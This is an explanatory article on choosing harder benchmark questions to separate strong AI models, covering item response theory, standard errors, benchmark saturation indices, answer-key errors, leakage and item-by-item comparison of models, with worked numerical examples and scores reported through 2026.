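# Difficulty-based sampling: choosing harder benchmark questions to tell strong AI models apart

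## Benchmarks, accuracy scores and the idea of keeping only harder questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers, and researchers compare language models by the share each one gets right. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close together to show which model is better. Difficulty-based sampling gets more use out of an old benchmark by estimating how hard each question is and keeping only the harder ones, so that the scores spread out again.

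Psychologists have long matched test questions to test takers. In *Data Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models and Text-to-Image Models* (Hewlett Packard Labs, 2024), Xu, Saranathan and colleagues proposed picking questions for language models with readability formulas, which rate how hard a text is to read. Researchers have since tried other estimates of difficulty, including trained predictors and earlier models' answers.

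### Items, answer keys and leaderboards

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and its answer key is the answer that counts as correct. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of commonsense reasoning made up of sentences with a gap and two possible fillers. In the copy in Hugging Face's public library of models and data sets, one item reads "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases". The options are Sarah and Maria, and the correct answer is Maria. A twin item replaces "easier" with "harder", which changes the answer to Sarah. A model that always picks Sarah, perhaps because the name is near the word "surgeon", gets one of the two items right.

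*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One of them is "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, replied that coughing can help, which is false according to the answer key. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. In the multiple-choice version, a model's score on a question is the share of probability it gives to the true answers, so it can earn a fraction of a point, whereas a WinoGrande item earns one point or none.

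Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly, usually given as a percentage. Guessing gives about 50% on WinoGrande, so only the upper half of the scale can show real differences. In 2019, people scored 94% and the best model scored 79.1%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists later scores of 80.2% for the largest LLaMA 2 model, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4. Researchers usually report accuracy on the 1,267 validation items because the answers to the test items are not public.

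A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by such scores. Xu and colleagues took their results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which listed more than 10,000 models and used six benchmarks, including WinoGrande and TruthfulQA.

### The chance error in a score

A model's accuracy depends partly on which items happen to be in the benchmark. Another set of similar items would have given a slightly different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error that comes from this draw. Where each answer is simply right or wrong, it is

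SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

with p for the accuracy as a fraction and n for the number of items. A model that gets 82% on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from about 79.6% to 84.4%.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so keeping a tenth of the items makes it about three times as large. The same 82% on 100 items has a standard error of 3.8 points. Every method that discards items increases the standard error in this way, so a method that spreads scores out has to widen the gaps between models enough to offset the increase.

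The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they aren't. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests repeat one question in many languages. For one such reading test, Miller found that the proper standard error was about three times the naive one. The same concern applies to WinoGrande, where roughly two thirds of the items belong to a twin pair.

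NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula is the right starting point for generalized accuracy, but it overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, where the selection of questions adds no error. A subset of hard questions is no longer a random draw from the original pool. At best it represents a pool of hard questions, so its average estimates something other than accuracy on the full benchmark.

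Leaderboards tend to print scores without these statistics. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for computing them, re-analyses one public comparison of models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest observed on that benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a count in which nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show signs of saturation.

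### Difficulty and discrimination

Accuracy gives every item the same weight. Difficulty-based sampling starts from the observation that items differ, and two of their properties matter most.

A question's difficulty is the likelihood that a test-taker gets it wrong. Teachers often use the opposite scale. In the University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide to classroom tests, difficulty is the percentage of students who answer correctly, so a high number means an easy question. Difficulty depends on the test-takers as well as the question. NIST estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of demanding science questions, was for 22 leading models. Its estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. People and models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for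 people. NIST leaves both explanations open.

Questions that are hard for current models can also become easy for later ones. Both example benchmarks already contain items that their makers chose for being hard for particular models. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this check. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and removed items whose answers the classifiers could predict too easily. This removed about 31,000 items and left 12,282. They did this to remove accidental clues to the answer rather than to spread out scores, but models of the time did badly on the resulting test. A few years later, GPT-4 came within seven points of the human score.

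Discrimination is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with a model's ability. It is high when strong models get the item right and weak ones get it wrong. An item that every model fails has maximum difficulty but doesn't help tell the models apart. *IDGen* (2024), on generating test questions for language models, gives the example of a question worth three points. If two models both score 0, the difficulty is at its maximum of 3 and the discrimination is 0. If one scores 0 and the other 3, the difficulty falls to 1.5 and the discrimination rises to 1, so the easier question is more useful for comparing the two models. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) made the same point early on about items that all language systems fail or all pass. It also brought in item response theory, a family of statistical models from human testing that estimates item difficulty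 and test-taker ability together.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that very easy and very hard items tend to have low discrimination. GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, which consist largely of very hard items, had the lowest average discrimination of the benchmarks in the study, while the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K, which mix easy and hard problems, had high averages. Keeping only the hardest questions is therefore a poor way to tell models apart.

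The University of Washington guide gives target difficulty values from a 1952 paper by the test theorist F. M. Lord. The ideal percentage of correct answers is somewhat above the midpoint between guessing and a perfect score, at about 74% for questions with four options and 85% for questions with two. WinoGrande questions have two options, and in the data of Xu and colleagues, model scores clustered around 82%. They clustered even though the average WinoGrande question was, by Lord's figures, already close to the ideal difficulty for those models.

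An average score doesn't show which items each model failed, though. Several models could score 82% on a 1,000-item benchmark where some models fail each item and others pass it. They could also score 82% because they all pass the same 820 items and fail the same 180, in which case no choice of items from that benchmark will separate them. The models may also be about equally good. Choosing items well helps only if the models differ in ability and some items distinguish between them.

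Discrimination can even be negative, meaning that stronger test-takers do worse on an item than weaker ones. The Washington guide mentions one cause, a mistake in the answer key, which makes students who know the material lose the point for choosing the correct answer. Benchmarks can have the same fault. When Lin and colleagues had an outsider choose between a true and a false answer on 100 TruthfulQA questions, the outsider disagreed with the key on 7%, although they suspected that some of these were the outsider's own mistakes. Stronger models can also do worse when the key is correct. Larger models of 2021 generally did worse on TruthfulQA than smaller ones because they had learned popular falsehoods more thoroughly. Strong models may therefore fail an item because it is hard in an interesting way or because its key is wrong.

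### Two reasons for keeping a subset

Most research on smaller benchmarks aims to cut the cost of testing, not to spread scores further apart. Xu and colleagues estimate that the HELM project, a broad comparison of language models, spent roughly $50,000 to test 30 models on 13 tasks. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 119 papers on benchmark compression, in which evaluators run part of a test and use it to estimate the score or ranking that the full test would give. They report that on several well-known benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the items can give results close to those of the full set. In this research, a subset is good if its results agree with those of the full benchmark.

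Difficulty-based sampling aims to separate models that score close together on the full benchmark. The main alternative is to write a harder benchmark, such as MMLU-Pro or Humanity's Last Exam, but new questions take time and money to write and check. Another option is to keep the easy questions and examine how models solve them. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a judge model compared pairs of complete, correct solutions, and predictions of ability on harder questions improved about fivefold over a baseline that had only the saturated scores. The gain was unreliable, however, and the method did no better than the baseline in four of the ten past periods that the researchers tested for mathematics and science.

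Xu and colleagues pursue both purposes in one paper and rightly treat them as separate use cases. They want the smaller substitute for the full benchmark to keep the distribution of scores close to the original, so a wider distribution would be an error there, but it is the goal of the difficulty-based subset.

A harder subset could in principle widen the gaps between models without changing their order. A natural check is rank preservation, the agreement between the models' order on the subset and their order on the full benchmark. This check is weak for models with close scores, which are the ones difficulty-based sampling is meant to tell apart. Ling and colleagues warn that a subset can preserve an overall ranking and still distort gaps or reverse models that are close together. The order of close models on the full benchmark is also partly due to chance. If the subset reverses two of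 them, it may have introduced an error or removed one, and we can't tell which from the two rankings alone.

The Washington guide notes that very easy and very hard items do little to tell test-takers apart, but that a test often needs them to cover the material. A subset meant to stand in for the full benchmark should keep such items in proportion, while one built to separate models has good reason to drop them.

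Ling and colleagues therefore place filters that keep difficult or discriminating items at the boundary of their field, because models are scored directly on the smaller set, with no attempt to recover the full score. They also describe benchmark repair, where developers remove faulty questions and accept that scores and rankings may change, and they insist that the result be validated as a new benchmark. Difficulty-based sampling needs the same validation. A model's 75% on the hard part of WinoGrande is a score on a different test from its 82% on the whole, and a wide spread of scores is not enough to justify the new test.

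## Why accuracy scores bunch together as models improve

A model can get much better at a subject and gain only a point or two on a benchmark about it, because most of the questions were already easy for it. Item response theory describes this with a curve. In the simplest version, each model has one number for its ability, each item has one number for its difficulty, and the chance p of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

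p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, p, the chance of a correct answer, is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so p rises to 73% at one unit above the item's difficulty, 95% at three and 99.3% at five. A sixth unit raises the odds from about 148 to 1 to about 403 to 1, but p only rises to 99.8%. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, where an item is so hard that a somewhat better model still fails it.

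### A worked example

An imaginary benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 700 are easy (difficulty −3), 200 are medium (difficulty 0) and 100 are hard (difficulty 3). Three models with abilities 2, 3 and 4 take the test. The table gives each model's expected number of correct answers, rounded to one decimal.

| Items | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Gain from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 easy | 695.3 | 698.3 | 699.4 | 4.0 |
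| 200 medium | 176.2 | 190.5 | 196.4 | 20.2 |
| 100 hard | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 46.2 |
| All 1,000 | 898.4 | 938.8 | 968.9 | 70.5 |

The models score 89.8%, 93.9% and 96.9%, a range of about 7 points. The easy items make up 70% of the benchmark but account for only 0.4 of those points. The 100 hard items account for 4.6, which makes keeping only hard items attractive.

As models improve, equal steps in ability raise the score by less. From ability 2 upwards, the successive gains on this benchmark would be 4.0, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.8 points, with the last step taking the score from 98.7% at ability 5 to 99.5% at ability 6. Chance error also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the gaps do. The separation between two models is the gap between their scores divided by the standard error of that gap. If the two scores are treated as independent, the separation is 3.3 for models of ability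 2 and 3, and 1.9 for models of ability 5 and 6. The second figure is just below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the difference in ability is the same.

The formula simplifies real benchmarks, where items differ in discrimination, a model can be good at one topic and bad at another, and guessing sets a minimum expected score. On a two-option benchmark such as WinoGrande, that minimum is 50%, so the curve runs from 50% to 100% and every gap is half as large as the formula gives.

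The ceiling also can't explain every cluster. The WinoGrande scores that Xu and colleagues collected bunched around 82%, well short of 100%. The flat lower end of the curve may be one reason. If 64% of the items were trivial for all the models and the other 36% were so hard that every model guessed, all of them would score about 82%, regardless of ability.

### Wrong keys, leaked questions and repeated tuning

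Wrong answer keys lower the score a flawless model would get. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 keys in the example are wrong, spread evenly over the difficulty levels, and no model gives the answer listed in a wrong key. The three scores drop to 87.1%, 91.1% and 94.0%. The range hardly changes, but a flawless model would now get 97%, so the best of the three can gain only three more points, though it seems to have room for six. The effect is greater on two-option items, because a model that answers a wrongly keyed item incorrectly earns the point. Each gap between scores then shrinks by a fraction equal to twice the share of wrong keys. Items with wrong keys also make up a larger share of the items models fail as the models improve, which is a particular problem for subsets of hard questions.

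Programming benchmarks use automatic tests as the answer key. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether the relevant code was in a model's training data.

That second problem is leakage, in which public benchmark questions get into training data through web pages. One study cited in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. A memorised item is easy even for a weak model, so leakage moves items to the flat part of the curve. If all three models in the example had memorised the same random half of the benchmark, they would score 94.9%, 96.9% and 98.4%, and the range would halve to 3.5 points. Uneven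 leakage can do more harm by changing the ranking. If only the weakest model had memorised that half, it would score 94.9% and rank above the middle model, which would score 93.9%.

OpenAI checked for this kind of exposure when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement, reports that the new model scored 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Because the models' training data might have included these historical vulnerabilities, OpenAI built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. On that version, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Leakage may account for part of the drop, but the recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, and it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much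 each contributes. The gap between the models was wider on the newer set, at 33.5 points compared with 21.5.

Scores can converge even if no questions leak. Developers run the same well-known benchmarks repeatedly while choosing training data, prompts and settings, and they keep whatever raises the score. If every company does this with the same fixed test, their models are all likely to adapt to its format and quirks. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because over the years that developers have used a benchmark, its questions may also have leaked and the models may have become more capable.

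### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues studied how widespread saturation is. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major model developers. They kept text-only ones with clear scoring rules, usable leaderboards and repeated use, then added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches. The final set has 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old.

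The team calls a benchmark saturated only when its top models are statistically tied and score near its ceiling. If the models are tied but not near the ceiling, the team calls the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model might still score higher.

To put a number on this, they take the gap between the first and the fifth model on the leaderboard and divide it by its standard error. The result, R, is the separation between those two models. The saturation index is

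index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have equal scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 at R = 1 and to 0.02 at R = 2. The team calls saturation "high" when the index is at least 0.7 (R below about 0.6) and "very high" when it is at least 0.9 (R below about 0.32).

This formula doesn't enforce the requirement that scores be near the ceiling, because the team has no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling and uses the best observed score instead. The leading model is therefore at the ceiling by construction. LiveBench, a general benchmark with regularly refreshed questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The team describes this as stagnation rather than a completed task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to more benchmarks and found a similar split. The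 mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had high saturation with top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar argues that a writing task leaves out information about what the reader wants, so no model can reach the top of the scale. The scoring may also be too coarse to tell good writing from better writing.

By the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the past 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. Leakage and repeated tuning would be expected to increase saturation with age, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more citations also tended to be more saturated, but not after controlling for age.

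Larger test sets were less saturated, and size and age had the most consistent effects in a regression that included all the factors. The effect of size is partly built into the measure because the standard error depends on the number of items. With the same five scores, a larger benchmark automatically gets a larger R and a lower index. More items do help to tell close models apart, but the formula for the standard error already shows this without a survey of 60 benchmarks.

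The team also found no sign that private test sets protect a benchmark, but only 4 of the 60 were private, so the comparison could have missed a considerable benefit. There was no meaningful difference between the 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and the 31 with free-form answers, a finding based on more data. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as leaks or wrong answers, were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average.

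### The index on MATH-500

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The top five models in the study's data scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which corresponds to nine failed problems for the fifth model and four for the first. With the ordinary formula, the standard error of the gap is

√( (0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 500 )

or about 0.7 percentage points. That makes R about 1.4 and the index 0.14, which the team's scale classes as "low" saturation. But *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* gives an index of 0.92, which is "very high".

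The difference arises because the team replaces n, the number of items, with its square root, so the 500 problems count as about 22. The standard error rises to 3.4 points and R falls to 0.3. They chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the real n the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and almost no saturation. That is a reason to want a scale that depends less on benchmark size, but the result isn't an estimate of chance error, because 500 independent problems provide much more information than 22.

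The same recalculation is possible for all five benchmarks that the team presents as case studies.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth model | R with √n | Index with √n | R with n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.001 |
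| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.001 |

With the square root of the number of items, none of the five benchmarks reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Taken literally, this would mean that even the 11.4-point gap on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam could be due to chance, although the team rightly says that this benchmark still separates the top models well. With the real number of items, the last three benchmarks clearly separate the first model from the fifth. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, goes from "high" saturation to practically none.

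The team tested how much this choice matters by using n instead of its square root. The order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 (18.3%) kept the same label. This change can only lower the index, so the other 49 all moved to less saturated labels, and the count of 29 would also be smaller. Comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth also changed the labels of about half the benchmarks. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

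Even with the ordinary standard error, MATH-500 doesn't reliably separate the first model from the fifth, because an R of 1.4 is still below 1.96. Both scores are also close to 100%, so the benchmark is saturated in the usual sense despite its "low" index. The label is confusing because the "low" group extends to an R of about 2.1 and includes benchmarks whose top five models are statistically indistinguishable. Comparing the two models problem by problem could change the conclusion. If the first model's four failures were all among the fifth model's nine, the two would differ on only five problems, all in the first model's favour, and R would rise to about 2.2. But with so few problems involved, one or two wrong answer keys could undo the result.

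Ulurmak and Kurban argue that saturation depends on which models are compared, how they are tested and how uncertain their scores are, so no fixed score can mark the point at which a benchmark is saturated. A benchmark can be saturated for the five best models and still separate them from weaker ones. A claim of saturation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models it covers, when they were tested and how large the gap between their scores is compared with its standard error.

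### Top scores in late 2026

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a table comparing its models with competitors. On GPQA Diamond, the science questions that NIST analysed, six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. The top five were within 2.3 points of each other. In the data from Akhtar and Reuel's team, where the best score was 87.7%, the top five were 4.8 points apart. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the standard error of the gap between two scores this high is about 2.2 points, and a 2.3-point lead is little reason to prefer the first model to the fifth. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, five models shared two scores, 97.5% and 98.5%. Small differences in such tables can also come from corrections and test settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the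 launch.

Some older benchmarks have disappeared from such tables. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked at four leading models in August 2026 and found no reported scores on MATH-500, the general knowledge test MMLU or the programming test HumanEval. They point out that developers can leave out a benchmark for reasons other than saturation, such as cost or marketing. Their data also show that a model can score near the top on a saturated test and still trail the leading models by a wide margin on harder ones. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 98.6% on MATH-500, which would have placed it third among the five leaders in the earlier study. On GPQA Diamond it scored 78.7%, about 15 points behind the best of the four leading models, and on Humanity's Last Exam it scored 11.2% against 64.7%.

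Companies also call a benchmark "saturated" when a single model scores high on it. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra saturates the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, with 98%. But the five models with scores in OpenAI's table range from 73.2% to 97.6%, so the tier still distinguishes between them. It may not do so for long, because scores have risen quickly. In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on that tier, according to a report on the later Claude Fable 5 by the news site The Decoder.

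Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In this benchmark, a model has to explore unfamiliar games, work out their rules and goals without instructions, and win in few moves. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, announced it on March 25, 2026, every leading model scored below 1% and the best scored 0.50%, Brian Buntz reported in *Research & Development World* (2026). Five weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* listed two newer models at 0.43% and 0.18%. These scores were also bunched together, but near zero. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

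On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, which is the same for all companies' models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a second setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score also required the second setup, Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Scores have therefore reached the maximum in the second setup, while GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup was more than a third of the scale below it.

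The September results also show scores bunching together within a single model. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. In the standard setup, the six scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the maximum level scored highest. In the second setup, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the maximum level came second to the level two steps below it. Someone who saw only the second set of scores could easily conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters on these games. In May, when the models won almost nothing, the scores would have been just as unhelpful for identifying the hard games.

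## When a wider spread of scores separates models better

A subset of hard questions can spread scores out because it keeps the questions on which the models really differ, or just because it has fewer questions, which makes scores vary more by chance. A good selection method has to widen the gaps between models by clearly more than a random subset of the same size would.

### True differences and chance differences

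The variance of a set of scores is the square of their standard deviation. If the chance errors have nothing to do with the models' abilities, it has two parts:

observed variance = true variance + chance variance

Suppose a group of models averages 82% and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4. On 1,000 items, chance adds a variance of about 1.5, so the scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On 100 random items, chance adds ten times as much variance, and the standard deviation rises to 4.3 points. The spread nearly doubles, but true differences account for only 21% of the variance, down from 73%.

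*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) shows that a small subset of questions can be misleading. Its estimates from the first 200 of 900 questions about long videos were two to four times as large as those from all 900. The researchers repeated the comparisons on 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions and found that the first 200 were not unusual. Between 32% and 36% of the random subsets reversed the direction of the effect, and the middle 95% of the estimates spanned about 10.5 points.

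Counting how many pairs of models an item divides has the same weakness as measuring spread, because it ignores which models answer correctly. If k of 12 models answer an item correctly, it divides k(12 − k) of the 66 pairs. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), 148 of 406 items on Indian financial regulation divided no pairs, while 134 items accounted for 68.9% of the divisions. An evaluator can drop the 148 items without losing any information about those 12 models. But the count is highest when six models pass and six fail, whether the six that pass are the strong ones, the weak ones or a random half.

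### The signal-to-noise ratio

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a wider spread of scores makes a benchmark more useful for choosing training data. Developers often train small models on several collections of text and assume that the best collection for a small model will also be the best for a large one. Using models trained on 25 collections, the team checked how often each benchmark ranked two small models in the same order as the two 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same collections.

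Signal here is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by the average. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often a benchmark put models in the right order, explaining about 63% of the variation between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise predicted this alone.

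On WinoGrande, the signal shrinks as models improve. Among models trained with about as much computing power as a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the OLMo 2 family, the signal was 11.8% and the noise 0.8%, a ratio of 14.1. At the level of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the signal was 4.6% and the noise 0.7%, a ratio of 6.6. These ratios are based on the gap between the best and worst models in each group, so they don't show that WinoGrande can separate two models with neighbouring scores. The noise was measured through repeated tests on the same items, so it also leaves out the variation that would come from choosing different items for the benchmark.

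### Subsets of the example benchmark

The imaginary benchmark from the previous section has 700 easy, 200 medium and 100 hard items. The table compares the models of ability 2 and 4 on the full benchmark and on three subsets.

| Items | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 7.05 | 0.83 | 8.5 |
| 300 medium and hard | 22.2 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| 100 hard | 46.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
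| 100 in the original proportions | 7.05 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The standard errors here treat the items as fixed and include only the randomness in the models' answers. Each answer has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of getting that item right. The standard error of the gap between the two models' scores is √(Σ p(1 − p)) / n, where the sum is over both models and all n items.

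Keeping only the hard items makes the gap 6.5 times as large, but it makes the standard error 7.5 times as large, so the separation falls from 8.5 to 7.4. Most of the lost information was in the medium items, and dropping only the easy ones barely lowers the separation. The hard subset still separates the models far better than the proportional sample, which has the same number of items but a separation of only 2.7.

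Selecting hard items makes the gap between models easier to see and gets most of the full benchmark's information from a tenth of the answers, though it adds no new information. An evaluator could then ask each hard item ten times. That would take 1,000 answers per model, as many as one run of the full benchmark, and the separation would be 23 if repeated answers are independent. The result would still depend on which 100 hard items the benchmark happened to include.

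The advantage of the hard items disappears for weaker models. For models with abilities 0 and 1, the full benchmark has a separation of 6.1, while the hard items and the proportional sample each have a separation of only 1.9. The hard items were chosen to separate the strongest models, and these two models fail nearly all of them.

### Comparing models item by item

The usual way to get the standard error of a gap is to calculate one for each score and combine them as if the models had taken different tests. But if both models took the same test, an unusually easy set of items raises both scores and hardly affects the gap. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference between the two models on each item and calculating the standard error from those differences. The equivalent formula is

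SE of gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. The more the models agree on which items are easy and which are hard, the smaller the error.

The choice of formula can decide whether a hard subset looks better than the full benchmark. In the example, the usual formula gives the full benchmark a standard error of 1.10 points and a separation of 6.4. The hard subset's separation stays at 7.4, so it looks better, but only because the formula counts the full benchmark's mix of easy and hard items as chance error, and the subset has no such mix. The item-by-item formula gives the full benchmark a standard error of 0.94 points and a separation of 7.5, about the same as the subset's. The 7.5 is lower than the 8.5 in the table because it accounts for chance in drawing the items as well as in answering them.

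When answers are simply right or wrong, the item-by-item comparison comes down to two counts. If model A alone solves b items and model B alone solves c, the separation is approximately

(b − c) / √(b + c)

Questions that both models pass or both fail don't appear in the formula. Removing them widens the gap between the models' scores, but the gap's standard error grows by the same factor, so the models are no easier to tell apart.

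*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the published results of 134 systems, submitted between 2023 and 2025, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The top ten systems all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, which leaves 164 tasks on which they differ. The leader solved 396 tasks and the eighth system 382, a gap of 2.8 points on the full benchmark that would be 8.5 points on the 164 tasks alone. A test based on b and c, the numbers of tasks that only one of the two systems solved, would give the same result for both sets of tasks. Liu and colleagues could not separate any of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the top thirty. A typical pair differed on 61 tasks, but their totals were only one task apart.

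*PolyRoute* (2026), which introduces a multilingual benchmark of 322 items, gives a formula for the smallest score gap between two systems that can be reliably detected. For an 80% chance of detection at the 1% significance level, the gap is 3.42 × √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which the two systems disagree and n is the number of items. The top five systems disagreed on an average of 3.6% of items, or about 12, so the smallest detectable gap was 3.6 points. A gap that large would require practically all 12 disagreements to favour the same system. The largest gap among the five was 2.8 points.

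Comparing models item by item saves a lot of testing. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the usual method needed a median of 2.15 times as many items to detect the same gap. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that item-by-item comparison can also show a clear order between models whose separate error bars overlap. Evaluators need each model's answers to individual items, which most score tables don't include.

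Asking each question several times can help even more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the randomness in a model's answers from the randomness in which questions a benchmark contains, and finds that the first is usually larger when two models are compared question by question. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by roughly 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual method. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and repeating the answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. In Miller's hypothetical test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

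Once models solve some tasks in a benchmark and fail others, the ordinary rules about chance error apply, however hard the tasks are. This holds even for very small benchmarks, which some evaluators defend on the grounds that the tasks are too hard to solve by luck. Wang does agree that a single success on a famous open problem would be impressive.

### Reliability

Separation is a measure for two models, and the corresponding measure for a whole group is reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between the models. In the example with an average score of 82%, reliability was 0.73 on 1,000 items and 0.21 on 100.

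An evaluator can't observe true variance, but can randomly divide the items into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. Each half is less reliable than the full test because it has fewer items, so the usual correction converts a correlation of r into 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.73 becomes 0.84. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this correction in a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers.

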